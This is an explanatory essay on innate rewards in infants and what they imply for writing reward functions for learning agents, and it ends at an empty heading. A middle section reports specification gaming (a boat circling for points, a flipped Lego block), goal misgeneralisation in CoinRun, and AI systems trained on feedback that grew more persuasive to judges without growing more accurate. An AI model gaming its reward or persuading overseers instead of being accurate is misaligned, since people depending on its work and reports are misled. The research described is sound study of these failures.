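# What innate rewards in infants suggest about specifying values for learning agents

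## What does it mean for a learner to be born with a reward?

An innate reward is a signal in the brain that marks an event as good or bad before the individual has had any chance to learn which it is. Sugar on a newborn's tongue triggers a positive signal, and a pinprick triggers a negative one. Developmental psychologists study innate rewards because these rewards seem to help determine which of an infant's many early behaviours last. Computer scientists face a related problem when they build programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and a rule that looks sensible can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

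The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier discovered the infant version at home, while trying to study for her dissertation exams. Her six-week-old son would not stop crying, so she tied the silk belt of her dress to his foot and to his mobile, so that every kick shook the mobile. He kicked more, and stopped kicking when the belt was no longer attached to his leg. *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) opens with this story and reviews the fifty years of experiments that grew out of it. In the usual experiment, a ribbon connects the infant's leg to an empty stand for three minutes, to the mobile for nine, and to the empty stand again for three. Infants aged two to three months doubled or tripled their kicking within a few minutes of the switch to the mobile.

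In the mobile experiments, the consequence of the kick helped sustain the kicking. Only the tied limb moved more, and when experimenters switched the ribbon to the other leg, the infants kicked more with that leg and less with the first. Excitement doesn't explain this pattern. Jean Piaget attributed his two-month-old's waving at toys above the crib to joy, but joy should make every limb move more. It remains unclear why a swinging mobile should count as a good consequence for a six-week-old whom nobody has taught to like mobiles.

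One proposal is that infants have an innate evaluator, a circuit built largely by genes that scores events as good or bad before the infant has learned about them. In the mobile experiment, it might score the bright movement or the infant's control over it, which Rovee-Collier thought was part of the attraction. The reward need not come from other people. In *Did I just do that?*, Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) showed six-month-olds coloured shapes on a screen whenever they vocalised, and the infants vocalised more within a single five-minute session, though nobody smiled or spoke in reply. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) revived the mobile experiment in *Meaning from movement and stillness* and explain the infant's discovery without a reward, as a sudden shift in a coupled system of baby, brain and surroundings. The mobile experiment is good evidence that consequences shape what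 an infant does, but weaker evidence that an inborn score causes the effect.

### Reward, learned value and the error between them

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, has exact terms for what that proposal leaves vague. The learner, called an agent, is in some state, takes an action, and reaches a new state with a number attached, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) gives the example of a person in a kitchen, where the fridge has a reward of 0, a chocolate bar has a reward of 10, and opening the fridge yields chocolate with probability 0.9.

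The fridge itself gives no reward, so an agent that considered only the reward for the next step would never walk over to it, even though the trip is worthwhile. The agent also needs a learned value, which is its estimate, built from experience, of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. For opening the fridge, the learned value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Agents of this kind choose by learned value, then use the reward they receive to correct the estimate.

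The correction uses the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

V(state) is the learned value of the situation the agent has just left, and r is the reward it got on leaving. V(next state) is the learned value of the situation it has arrived in. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; at 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The error is δ (delta). If things turned out better than the agent expected, δ is positive and V(state) goes up. The learning rate α (alpha) sets the size of the change, so the new V(state) is the old one plus αδ.

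Suppose that milk always follows a certain face and gives a reward of 1. The feed ends there, so the next state has a value of 0. If the infant starts by giving the face a value of 0, then with α = 0.5 and γ = 1 that value would change as follows.

| Feed | Value of the face before | Prediction error δ | Value of the face after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

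The value creeps towards 1 and the errors shrink, because milk that the infant already expects has little left to teach. Now let footsteps start to come before the face. They bring no milk, so r = 0, but they lead to a state worth 0.875, and the first error is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875. The footsteps pick up a value of about 0.44 without ever having come directly before milk. A single inborn score can spread a long way like this. If the face one day appears and no milk follows, δ is −0.875 and the value of the face drops by half. (Some of the brain's dopamine neurons appear to carry a signal much like δ.)

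Newborns show something close to that last case. Blass, Ganchrow and Steiner (1984), in *Classical conditioning in newborn humans 2-48 hours of age*, stroked infants' foreheads for ten seconds and then gave them a little sugar solution, eighteen times. The infants began to turn their heads and suck during the stroking itself. When the sugar stopped, seven of the eight infants cried. Only one of sixteen controls did, and these had received either sugar without stroking or sugar at an irregular delay after it. Eight infants is a small group, and crying is not a measurement of δ. But the controls had also stopped receiving sugar, and they differed in having had no stroke that reliably predicted it.

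Learning about real faces is less simple than the example in the table. *The ontogeny of face recognition* (2001) reports an experiment with 140 infants aged nine and twelve weeks. Calm infants came to prefer a researcher's face to a stranger's only if she had both given them sugar and made eye contact. Crying infants never formed the preference, although sugar and eye contact stopped their crying. In the formula, either r or α must therefore depend on the infant's mood and on where the adult is looking, but the result doesn't show which.

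When an infant gets milk, the reward r is the signal that an innate evaluator sends to the learning parts of the brain, not the milk itself. A full infant may get a much weaker signal from the same milk. Textbook diagrams show the reward arriving from the environment, but Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that this is misleading for animals, whose reward signals all arise inside them. Being born with a reward therefore means being born with the evaluator, and the infant still has to learn what faces and footsteps are worth.

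### Reflexes, biases of attention and rewards

Plenty of newborn behaviour doesn't depend on a reward. When someone strokes a newborn's cheek towards the lips, the baby opens its mouth and turns its head to latch on. UNSW Embryology's *Neural Exam* describes this response as part of the standard check. It is a reflex, which ties a stimulus directly to a movement, and it works the first time, whether or not milk follows.

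An attentional bias makes an infant look at or listen to one kind of thing for longer than others. It is a predisposition, meaning an unlearned tendency to look at or approach a kind of stimulus, and a predisposition may or may not involve reward. The bias can affect a good deal of what an infant learns, since infants learn little about what they never look at, but long looking does not show that the sight is rewarding. To test for reward, an experimenter has to make the sight or sound depend on some action and see whether the infant then performs that action more often.

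DeCasper and Fifer did this with the mother's voice. They made a recording of her reading a nursery rhyme depend on how her newborn sucked on a pacifier, and the newborns changed their sucking to turn the recording on. *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen* recounts that some researchers call this a listening bias and others an operant choice. Only the second label presupposes that the voice is reinforcing. A later experiment supports that label. It used yoked controls, infants who hear the same sounds as a partner regardless of what they do themselves, and found that the link between sucking and sound mattered for raising the rate of sucking. Even so, the mother's voice is a poor candidate for an innate reward. The infants had spent at most twelve hours with their mothers since birth, so they had presumably learned the voice in the womb. Their preference looks more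 like a learned value, which should fade when the reward behind it stops, as the newborns' response to stroking did.

Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026), in *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, are more sceptical about the earliest period. They class a newborn's looking, rooting and sucking as reflexive, and they think infants probably don't evaluate events in the first two weeks. Some of the conflict with the sugar experiment may be a matter of definition, because most of the evaluations they list, such as whether an event serves a goal, require more than a circuit that responds to sweetness. But they also list whether an event is pleasant, so some disagreement remains. On that point, the study of stroked newborns provides data, while the framework is a hypothesis. The framework still seems right as a warning against assuming that a reward lies behind every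 newborn movement.

### Three levels and two gaps

Natural selection shaped the innate evaluators by their effect on fitness, or reproductive success, but no circuit in a baby computes how much a feed adds to its fitness. Singh and colleagues formalize this arrangement. In their framework, a fitness function scores an agent's whole lifetime, and a reward function supplies the numbers from which the agent learns along the way. The best reward function is the one that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it may face. That makes three levels, with fitness at the top, innate reward in the middle and learned values at the bottom. For an artificial agent, the designer's intention takes the place of fitness.

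A reward can differ from fitness without being faulty. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people care more about food or love than about maximising their number of descendants. Descendants arrive too late for their number to help a person learn how to eat. Citing Singh and colleagues, the paper adds that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better on the true objective when they train on a proxy for it. The proxy becomes a problem when, because of circumstances or a clever enough learner, pursuing it no longer serves the true objective.

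Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the everyday example of a student who is rewarded for correct homework and copies the answers from someone else. In one of its artificial examples, the designers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent just flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game got points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones. Better learning can make this worse, because a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weak one would miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with more recent AI systems, which received feedback on their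 answers and became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate.

The other gap, between the reward and the learned values, comes from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a goal that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. *Reward Function Design* gives the everyday example of the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. Their innate reward function would score the drug as good, but they judge the plan to take it by its learned value, which is low. Since they never take the drug, the reward never corrects that estimate. This isn't a failure for the person, but the same independence from the reward would be a problem for a designer who had written the reward and expected the agent to follow it.

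Langosco and colleagues produced a cleaner case in a video game called CoinRun. The agent got 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. Nothing was wrong with the reward, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) likewise stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a learner can come to pursue the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. "Goal" may be too strong a word for a habit of running right, and Langosco and colleagues use it only where the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing some reward explains its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it is an unoptimised device.

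It is hard to tell from the reward which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents tended to favour shape. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents trained to seek one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

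It is unclear whether these agents have a sensitive period, developmental scientists' term for a span of development in which a given experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. The agents' early goals might last because an established preference blocks the learning of a new one, or because the network becomes harder to change as training goes on. Brown and Young consider their results consistent with both explanations, but only the second would resemble a sensitive period.

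The designer of a learning agent has to deal with both gaps at once, by choosing a reward that makes the learner both able to do what the designer intended and want to do it. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, notes that a reward has to drive learning effectively and also avoid unintended consequences, and these two demands can conflict. The boat's points for green blocks, for example, were meant to make the race easier to learn.

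An agent can become competent without acquiring the values its designers intended, as the CoinRun agent did. Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures are potentially more dangerous than plain incompetence, because an agent that loses its skills in a new setting causes accidents, while one that keeps them can use them to pursue the wrong goal. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward function, made the agent much more likely to go for the coin wherever it was.

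## What do newborns find rewarding?

Looking at something for a long time is weak evidence that a newborn finds it rewarding. A better test is whether the newborn will work to get it. An innate reward must also have its effect before the infant could have learned to value it, and few candidates clearly meet both conditions.

Newborns may recognise a voice without working to hear it. When sleeping newborns hear a recording of the word "baby", their brain responses differ depending on whether their mother or a stranger is speaking. In the experiment in *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*, newborns about 31 hours old could play that one word by sucking on a pacifier. The 36 infants who could hear their mother in some minutes and a stranger in others sucked 28.7 times a minute for their mother and 27.0 times for the stranger, a difference well within chance. Perhaps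 half a second of the mother's voice isn't worth the effort. But newborns also behave erratically, and the researchers had to exclude another 29 infants, mostly for drowsiness. Such an experiment could easily miss a small reward, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

### Sweet and bitter tastes

Taste is the strongest candidate for an innate reward. For *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities* (1983), researchers filmed 23 newborns as they tasted water, sucrose, bitter quinine or urea, and the scorers did not know which liquid was which. Some facial features appeared with every liquid, but others were associated with a particular taste and appeared more often with stronger solutions. King reports that 27 human infants made such faces before their first feed, and that the faces of great apes and gibbons were almost identical. The infants can't have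 learned these reactions from milk. Fetuses can taste by the last trimester, but it's hard to see how they would learn in the womb that quinine is bad.

A newborn's facial reaction to sugar doesn't bring the sugar, and it might be only a reflex. Sucking is closer to working for a reward, because it brings the liquid. According to *The Influence of Taste Liking*, newborns' sucking matches their facial reactions to sweet and bitter, and the amount they take in also does to some extent. The newborns whom Blass and colleagues stroked before giving them sugar also learned to suck during the stroking, so infants can learn to connect sugar with the events that come before it.

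Rats react in much the same way, sticking out their tongues for sucrose and gaping at quinine. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that researchers use these "liking" reactions to measure how pleasant a taste is. Sucrose can also make an infant's brain release enough of its own opioids to dull pain. However, the difference in infants' facial expressions can be modest. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports three to five percent more liking expressions for sucrose than for water, up to the age of six months.

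The value of food depends on hunger, and an animal may have to learn that too. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full and stopped the lever from delivering anything. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. Their innate evaluator presumably scored food low when they were full, but their learned value of pressing didn't change until they had eaten while full.

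### Voices and smells

Newborns will work to hear their mother's voice if they can hear enough of it. The Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother’s voice* describes DeCasper and Fifer's 1980 experiment, in which ten newborns chose between recordings by how long they paused between bursts of sucking. One recording was of their own mother reading a Dr. Seuss story, and the other was of another infant's mother reading the same story. Eight of the ten shifted their pauses in the direction that played their own mother's voice.

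Dahl, Armstrong-Carter and van den Bos (2024), in *Wanting to matter and learning to care*, treat this as an early case of infants seeking a social goal. Later experiments suggest, more narrowly, that newborns work for sounds they knew from the womb, whether or not those sounds come from someone they know. *Mothers say "baby"* recounts that newborns can tell their father's voice from another man's but don't work harder to hear it. They do prefer a version of their mother's voice filtered to sound as it would in the womb. Spence and Freeman found that whispered voices were not reinforcing, although newborns could hear them and tell them apart. In another experiment, newborns whose mothers had read a rhyme aloud during pregnancy sucked more for that rhyme than for a new one, even when a stranger read it.

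It is less clear how those sounds became valuable. *The role of mother's voice in the organization of brain function* (1994) reports that the mother's voice is the most intense sound in the amniotic fluid, so the fetus has plenty of chances to learn it. But learning to value a sound requires a reward, and no obvious reward follows the voice in the womb, where food arrives all the time. Familiarity may itself be an innate reward. A circuit that scored any frequently heard sound as good could produce all these results without inborn information about voices. It would also explain why newborns of bilingual mothers respond equally to both languages. This is a guess, and such a circuit would have to coexist with infants' attraction to new things.

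WAIMH's *Smell, Taste, and Flavor* (2007) reports that newborns prefer their mother's breast unwashed and can recognise her by smell within hours of birth. The sense of smell works by the last trimester, so newborns may have learned this preference before birth too. The preference also shows only which smell they favour, not whether they would do anything new to get it.

### Soft contact

In the 1950s, most psychologists thought that infants came to love their mothers because mothers brought food. On that view, the mother is a conditioned reinforcer, something neutral that becomes rewarding by being paired with a reward. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, tested this by giving each of eight newborn macaques two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, the other was bare wire mesh, and both were warm. Four monkeys got their milk from the cloth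 mother and four from the wire one.

Over 165 days, the monkeys consistently spent more time on the cloth mother than on the wire one, whichever one fed them. As they grew older, those fed by the wire mother responded to it less and to the cloth mother more. If milk were what made a mother valuable, the opposite should have happened.

The monkeys also worked for the cloth mother. At 40 to 50 days old, the first four could open a door to look at the cloth mother, the wire mother, another infant monkey or an empty box. They opened it about equally often for the cloth mother and the other monkey, and no more often for the wire mother than for the empty box. After Harlow separated them from their artificial mothers, how much they handled a three-part mechanical lock depended strongly on whether they had just found the cloth mother behind the door.

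The sight of a cloth mother is not an innate reward, however. Monkeys that had grown up without an artificial mother looked at the cloth one no more than at the wire one, and its presence seemed to frighten them. When they were 250 days old, Harlow put both mothers in their cages. They screamed and kept away for the first 12 to 48 hours, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. They were eating solid food by then, and neither mother gave milk. The monkeys seem to have had an innate reward for soft contact, or perhaps for something to cling to, and the sight of the cloth mother gained its value by leading to that contact.

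One monkey shows how arbitrary such a learned value can be. It was born a month early, before Harlow had made a face for its artificial mother, and spent 180 days with a mother whose head was a plain wooden ball. When Harlow later gave it two mothers with painted faces, it turned their heads round to show the blank backs, and did so again each time the experimenter turned the faces forwards. By the working test, this monkey found a blank ball rewarding, which natural selection is very unlikely to have prepared it to do.

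Evidence from eight monkeys can't settle what human newborns find rewarding, and the human evidence here mostly concerns calming. In *A new look at some old mechanisms in human newborns*, a pacifier immediately changed newborns' crying, heart rate and movement, while sucrose affected the same measures on a very different timescale. This suggests that touch and taste act through partly separate routes. But a pacifier provides touch inside the mouth, which is quite different from being held, and calming an infant with something an adult supplies doesn't show that the infant would work to get it.

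### Smiles and greetings

Rigoli's review of innate incentives, which are outcomes that evolution has made good or bad, begins with food, water, sexual partners and pain. These matter to virtually everyone. People differ in how much they value each one, and experience can change that value, but Rigoli thinks experience is unlikely to erase it completely. The review also lists cognitive motives, such as curiosity, and social ones. The evidence for the social motives is that very young children in every culture studied seek bonding, joint attention and collaboration with adults. But other people have fed and comforted all of these children, so they could have learned that people are worth approaching.

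In *Gaze-contingent reinforcement learning reveals incentive value of social signals*, Vernetti, Smith and Senju (2017) tried to separate the two explanations by testing 64 three-year-olds and 64 adults. Each participant saw two women on a screen, or two spheres with arrows inside. Looking at one of the pair for 400 milliseconds started a short video, followed by six seconds of either a cartoon or a blank screen. In the videos, one woman smiled, said "hello" and turned towards where the cartoon would appear, while the other frowned, made a negative sound and turned away. The smiling woman led to the cartoon for some participants, and the frowning woman did for others.

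The children learned faster when the smiling woman led to the cartoon. When the frowning woman led to it, their choices rose clearly above chance in only one of the four blocks of ten trials. Vernetti and colleagues argue that a smile has learned value, because it usually comes before something good. They reason that if children simply enjoyed the smile, those in the frowning condition should have drifted back towards the smiling woman, which they didn't.

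That argument works only if a smile is worth more than a cartoon. Suppose the cartoon is worth 10, the smile 3, and the frown and blank screen nothing. When the cartoon follows the smile, looking at the smiling woman earns 13 and looking at the other earns 0. When the cartoon follows the frown, looking at the frowning woman earns 10 and looking at the smiling one earns 3. A child should still learn to choose the frowning woman, but more slowly, because the gap is 7 instead of 13. With spheres instead of faces, the gap would be 10. Across both age groups, performance with the spheres fell between the two conditions with faces. A modest inborn pleasure in smiles would therefore fit the results about as well as a learned value, and three-year-olds have had plenty of time to learn what smiles lead to. Newborns look longer at face-like patterns than at others, but that shows only a predisposition.

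### The reward circuit in infancy

The brain circuit that researchers most often link to reward begins in the ventral tegmental area, a small group of cells in the midbrain. Many of these cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger, and their fibres run to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in approaching things and repeating rewarded actions. Anatomical studies show that this connection forms before birth. However, the Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* reports that dopamine does not cause pleasure, which it traces instead to "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in size in rats. A newborn's contented face after sugar and the signal it uses to learn to expect sugar might therefore come from different parts of the brain.

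Hare, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Tegmental Area Functional Connectivity*, looked for signs of this circuit at work in 94 one-month-olds. They scanned the infants' brains during sleep, tracking changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Using about eleven minutes of usable data per infant, they measured how closely activity in the two regions rose and fell together, and found positive connectivity on average (effect size d = 0.44).

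That number is the average connectivity divided by the spread between infants, so it measures how consistently connectivity exceeded zero rather than how strong it was. The average correlation was only about 0.05, so one region's activity accounted for roughly 0.25% of the variation in the other's. The spread was so wide that perhaps a third of the infants had no positive connectivity.

When the infants were six months old, their caregivers answered questions about energetic play, such as how often the baby enjoyed bouncing on a lap. Infants with stronger connectivity at one month tended to enjoy such play less (β = −0.32), scoring about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of connectivity. Connectivity had no detectable link with enjoyment of calm play, or with how cheerful the infants seemed to trained observers. Hare and colleagues suggest that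 a better connected circuit may need less stimulation, or that it may already help to restrain excitement. They had not firmly predicted the direction of the link, and a positive one would have been just as easy to explain.

None of this is evidence of reward learning. The sleeping infants received no rewards during the scan and had nothing to predict, so there was no reward prediction error to detect. Activity in two regions can also rise and fall together because a third region drives both, and a blood-oxygen signal doesn't measure dopamine specifically. To test for reward learning, researchers would need to give awake infants expected and unexpected rewards, such as milk, and check whether the brain's response shrinks as the infants come to expect them. Hare and colleagues say it remains unknown how this connection affects behaviour in infancy.

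Researchers can change dopamine levels in young rats and observe the effects. Opendak, Raineki and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional Control of Infant Rat Social Behavior*, studied a different branch of the dopamine system, which runs from the ventral tegmental area to the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats. Some pups lived with a mother who had too little bedding and handled them roughly. Others received repeated shocks, either alone or beside an anaesthetised mother. Dopamine in the amygdala rose in the roughly handled pups and in those shocked beside their mother, but not in those shocked alone. NYU Langone, where many of the researchers worked, reports that pups from the stressful nests spent at least 90% less time near their mothers than pups from comfortable nests.

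When the researchers blocked dopamine in the amygdala, the stressed pups' social behaviour returned to normal. When they used light to stimulate the same pathway in normally reared pups, the pups approached others less. Dopamine's effect depends on where it arrives, and in the amygdala it seems to suppress social behaviour, the opposite of what its reputation as the brain's reward chemical would suggest. Hu, Packard and Opendak (2022), in *Social Regulation of Negative Valence Systems During Development*, add that switching off the amygdala makes ordinary pups more sociable at 23 days old but not at 14 days. Stress in the mother's presence seems to make this suppression start earlier.

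These experiments show that dopamine can change how readily a pup approaches its mother, but they don't explain why she attracts the pup. Zelmanoff and colleagues (2025) separated pups from their mothers, then reunited them, and found that the hormone oxytocin also has a specific role in how pups behave towards their mothers.

The table rates each candidate by how well the evidence shows both that it is rewarding and that its value is inborn.

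| Candidate | Best evidence | Main doubt | Strength as an innate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Faces before the first feed; more sucking; newborns learn what predicts sugar | The faces may be reflexes | Strong |
| Bitter taste (as a punishment) | Distinct faces before the first feed; less sucking | Both reactions may be reflexes | Fairly strong |
| Soft contact | Harlow's monkeys sought it without food and worked to see the cloth mother | Few monkeys; the human evidence mostly concerns calming | Strong in monkeys, moderate in humans |
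| Mother's voice | Newborns change their sucking to hear it | They probably learned it in the womb | Weak, though clearly rewarding |
| Familiar sounds in general | Newborns suck more for a rhyme they heard before birth | An unknown reward in the womb may have given the sounds their value | Possible |
| Mother's smell | Newborns prefer her unwashed breast | A preference only, and perhaps a learned one | Weak |
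| Smiles and greetings | Three-year-olds learn faster when a smile leads to a cartoon | Three years of experience with smiles | Weak |
| A mobile that moves with each kick | Infants of two to three months kick more | The reward could be the movement or the infant's control over it | Moderate |

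## How can genes reward something an infant cannot yet recognise?

Genes can easily reward sweetness. Taste cells on the tongue respond to sugar, and their signals reach the brainstem by much the same route in everyone, so an inherited circuit on that route can assign them a value. Adults also care about things they have no receptor for, such as a friend, a debt or their own death, and they take years to learn what these are. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner asked how genes could make anyone want or fear such things.

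Turner's main example is the fear of death. Genes can direct the growth of a circuit that reacts to a pattern in the signals from the eye, because those signals arrive along the same nerve in every baby. But each person has to learn the concept of death, and genes don't determine which neurons will represent it. Genes therefore can't connect those neurons to a circuit for fear. The same limit applies to other learned concepts, such as "my friend". An engineer who wants an AI system to value trees has a similar difficulty. Before training, nobody can write code that reads the system's estimate of how many trees there are, because nobody knows where in its network the concept of a tree will form.

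### Testing the premises

Three premises together imply that no inherited circuit can fire when, and only when, someone thinks of a friend. First, people learn concepts such as "my friend" during their lives. Second, the neurons that represent a learned concept differ from person to person. Third, an inherited circuit can respond to a concept only if genes fixed its connection to those neurons beforehand.

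An infant has to learn to recognise its friends, since genes can't contain a description of someone it has yet to meet, but some responses to simpler things, such as the general pattern of a face, may not need learning. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) describes neurons in a higher association area of the chick brain that respond strongly to a schematic face, even in chicks that have never seen a face. The same neurons respond much less when the pattern is upside down or lopsided. The signal may come from an older part of the brain, but a fairly abstract response can evidently exist before any relevant experience.

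The size of the genome also limits what genes can specify. In the discussion after Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between neurons. The genome's three billion letters can hold at most six billion bits, so even one bit per connection would need about 17,000 times as much room. The genome therefore can't specify each connection individually. But a short rule can build a large regular structure, and a single small circuit takes up little room, so the genome's size doesn't rule out any particular inherited circuit.

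Byrnes thinks that most people's concept of death lies in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps within the same millimetre, but doubts that it uses the same individual neurons. Some young children have no such concept. Turner points out that brain areas develop quite differently in people blind from birth. A circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would be checking the wrong place in them, yet they care about others. This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on location alone.

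The premise about fixed connections is the weakest. Genes could give a circuit many loose connections and let learning keep the useful ones, or they could make it very likely that the infant learns the right concept at the right time. Turner accepts that genes shape values indirectly, but put the chance that they directly reach several interesting concepts at about 3%. At least four indirect routes have some support, though they range from well demonstrated to mostly conjectural.

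### A crude detector that selects what the infant sees

The simplest way is for genes to make the infant look at the right things and leave the rest to learning. Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed that newborns of many species have a mechanism called Conspec, which directs their attention towards anything resembling a face. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) describes its template as little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. A separate system, Conlern, then learns the features of individual faces from those that Conspec has led the infant to look at.

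Within hours of birth, human newborns follow a moving schematic face better than a scrambled, blank or upside-down one (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015, *Origins of Knowledge*). But by then most have had time to look at real faces. Chicks avoid this problem because they can walk soon after hatching and experimenters can keep them from seeing any face until the test.

Rosa Salva and colleagues showed chicks and human newborns the same two images: a photograph of a human face, and visual noise with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The chicks stood in a runway with one image at each end, while the newborns saw the two together. Both species turned towards the face more often. The newborns also looked at it for longer, and the chicks walked up to it and stayed there.

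Earlier experiments with chicks had ruled out several simpler explanations. Chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a box covered with cut-up pieces of hen's pelt, which had the same texture but no head. A hen's head mounted on a rotating box attracted them as much as the whole hen. A stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat were just as attractive, although polecats eat chickens. Such a crude detector is good enough in a nest, because nearly everything with a face there is a hen or another chick.

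It is less certain that the human version detects faces at all. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, explain newborns' preference for faces by two general biases, one for patterns with more elements in the upper half and one for patterns with more elements at the wider end of their outline. Newborns preferred three blobs scattered across the top of a shape to three blobs arranged like a face. They also preferred a scrambled photograph with most of the features near the top to a photograph of a normal face. If newborns had a template for faces, they should have preferred the more facelike image in both cases.

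Defenders of a face detector cite an experiment with negatives, in which swapping light and dark removed newborns' preference for an upright face-like pattern over an inverted one, although the upright one was still top-heavy. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that newborns may simply find negatives harder to make out, in which case the missing preference is weak evidence for a face detector. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that neither chicks' behaviour nor electrical recordings from newborns' brains show a general bias towards top-heavy patterns. Versace and Vallortigara list top-heavy patterns among those that newborns follow less well than faces, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on scattered blobs.

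Reynolds and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, favour a third explanation, the binocular correlation model. It assumes that newborns look at whatever produces the best match between the images in their two eyes. Faces match well because their eyes are about as far apart as the infant's own. A humanoid robot with this kind of vision reproduced many of the newborns' preferences without any stored image of a face. It did not reproduce the difference between upright and inverted faces, but Reynolds and Roth suggest that adding a bias towards the upper visual field might fix this. The model would also need substantial changes to apply to chicks, whose eyes point sideways.

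The evidence for an inherited face detector is therefore strong in chicks and unsettled in human newborns. This difference matters less than it might seem for explaining how genes can target a learned concept, because even a bias towards top-heavy patterns would often lead a baby's gaze to a face. By three months, infants prefer a real face even to a scrambled one with more features at the top, so they have learned something more specific than their initial bias.

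There is less evidence that the early bias makes later expertise possible. Monkeys reared without seeing faces showed no interest in them and did not develop the brain areas that normally specialise in faces. The researchers took this as evidence against an inborn interest. But Kobylkov and Vallortigara note that normally reared monkeys looked at faces before those areas had formed, and that long deprivation might damage an inborn detector. Rosa Salva and colleagues cite another experiment in which macaques with no experience of faces preferred them to objects.

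Conspec only directs the infant's gaze, so something else has to make a particular face rewarding. But Conspec still influences what infants learn, which is one reason researchers are interested in early social orienting in autism.

### A crude preference and a limited time

Chicks also become attached to the first conspicuous object they encounter and follow it, a process known as filial imprinting. Genes supply a rough attraction to things that stand out and a sensitive period in which the chick learns the details of whatever it is near. They don't have to specify what the mother hen looks like, because she is nearly always the most conspicuous thing around when a chick hatches.

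When something else is there first, the same process attaches the chick to the wrong thing. In experiments, chicks have imprinted on a red box, and young birds have also followed people. The circuit can be working normally in such cases. The chick has learned to recognise a conspicuous object, which in its usual surroundings would be its mother.

Imprinting on the wrong object can sometimes be reversed. In one experiment that Rosa Salva and colleagues review, chicks that had first imprinted on a red box came to prefer a stuffed hen after spending time with it. Chicks that met the hen first did not shift to the box. In another experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a live hen could not later imprint on a rotating cup or a toy windmill.

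The shift seems to come from a separate preference for hen-like things, which appears a few hours after certain kinds of general stimulation. Handling the chicks, letting them run about or playing them a hen's calls was enough to bring it out, without showing them a hen. This preference has its own sensitive period, which anaesthetics can delay. One system learns the details of a particular object, while another favours objects with a head. Together they make it easier for a chick to switch from a box to a hen than the reverse, which tends to correct mistakes.

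Some of the experience that imprinting relies on comes from the young bird itself. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species when they hatch, but Versace and Vallortigara describe Gottlieb's finding that this preference depends partly on the calls a duckling makes and hears while still in the egg. Genes don't have to encode the whole preference, because virtually every duckling gets this experience unless an experimenter silences it in the egg.

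Imprinting is well demonstrated in birds, and of the four routes it is the clearest case of an inherited circuit attaching an animal to a particular individual. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell uses the term "proxy matching" for the general idea that an inherited circuit needs to identify the right target only roughly, at one early stage, after which a learned concept can take over. Cannell extends this idea to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy, but its application to human motives is conjecture. For most of these examples, nobody has identified the inherited circuit or shown when the learned concept takes over.

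### A simple event that labels a difficult concept

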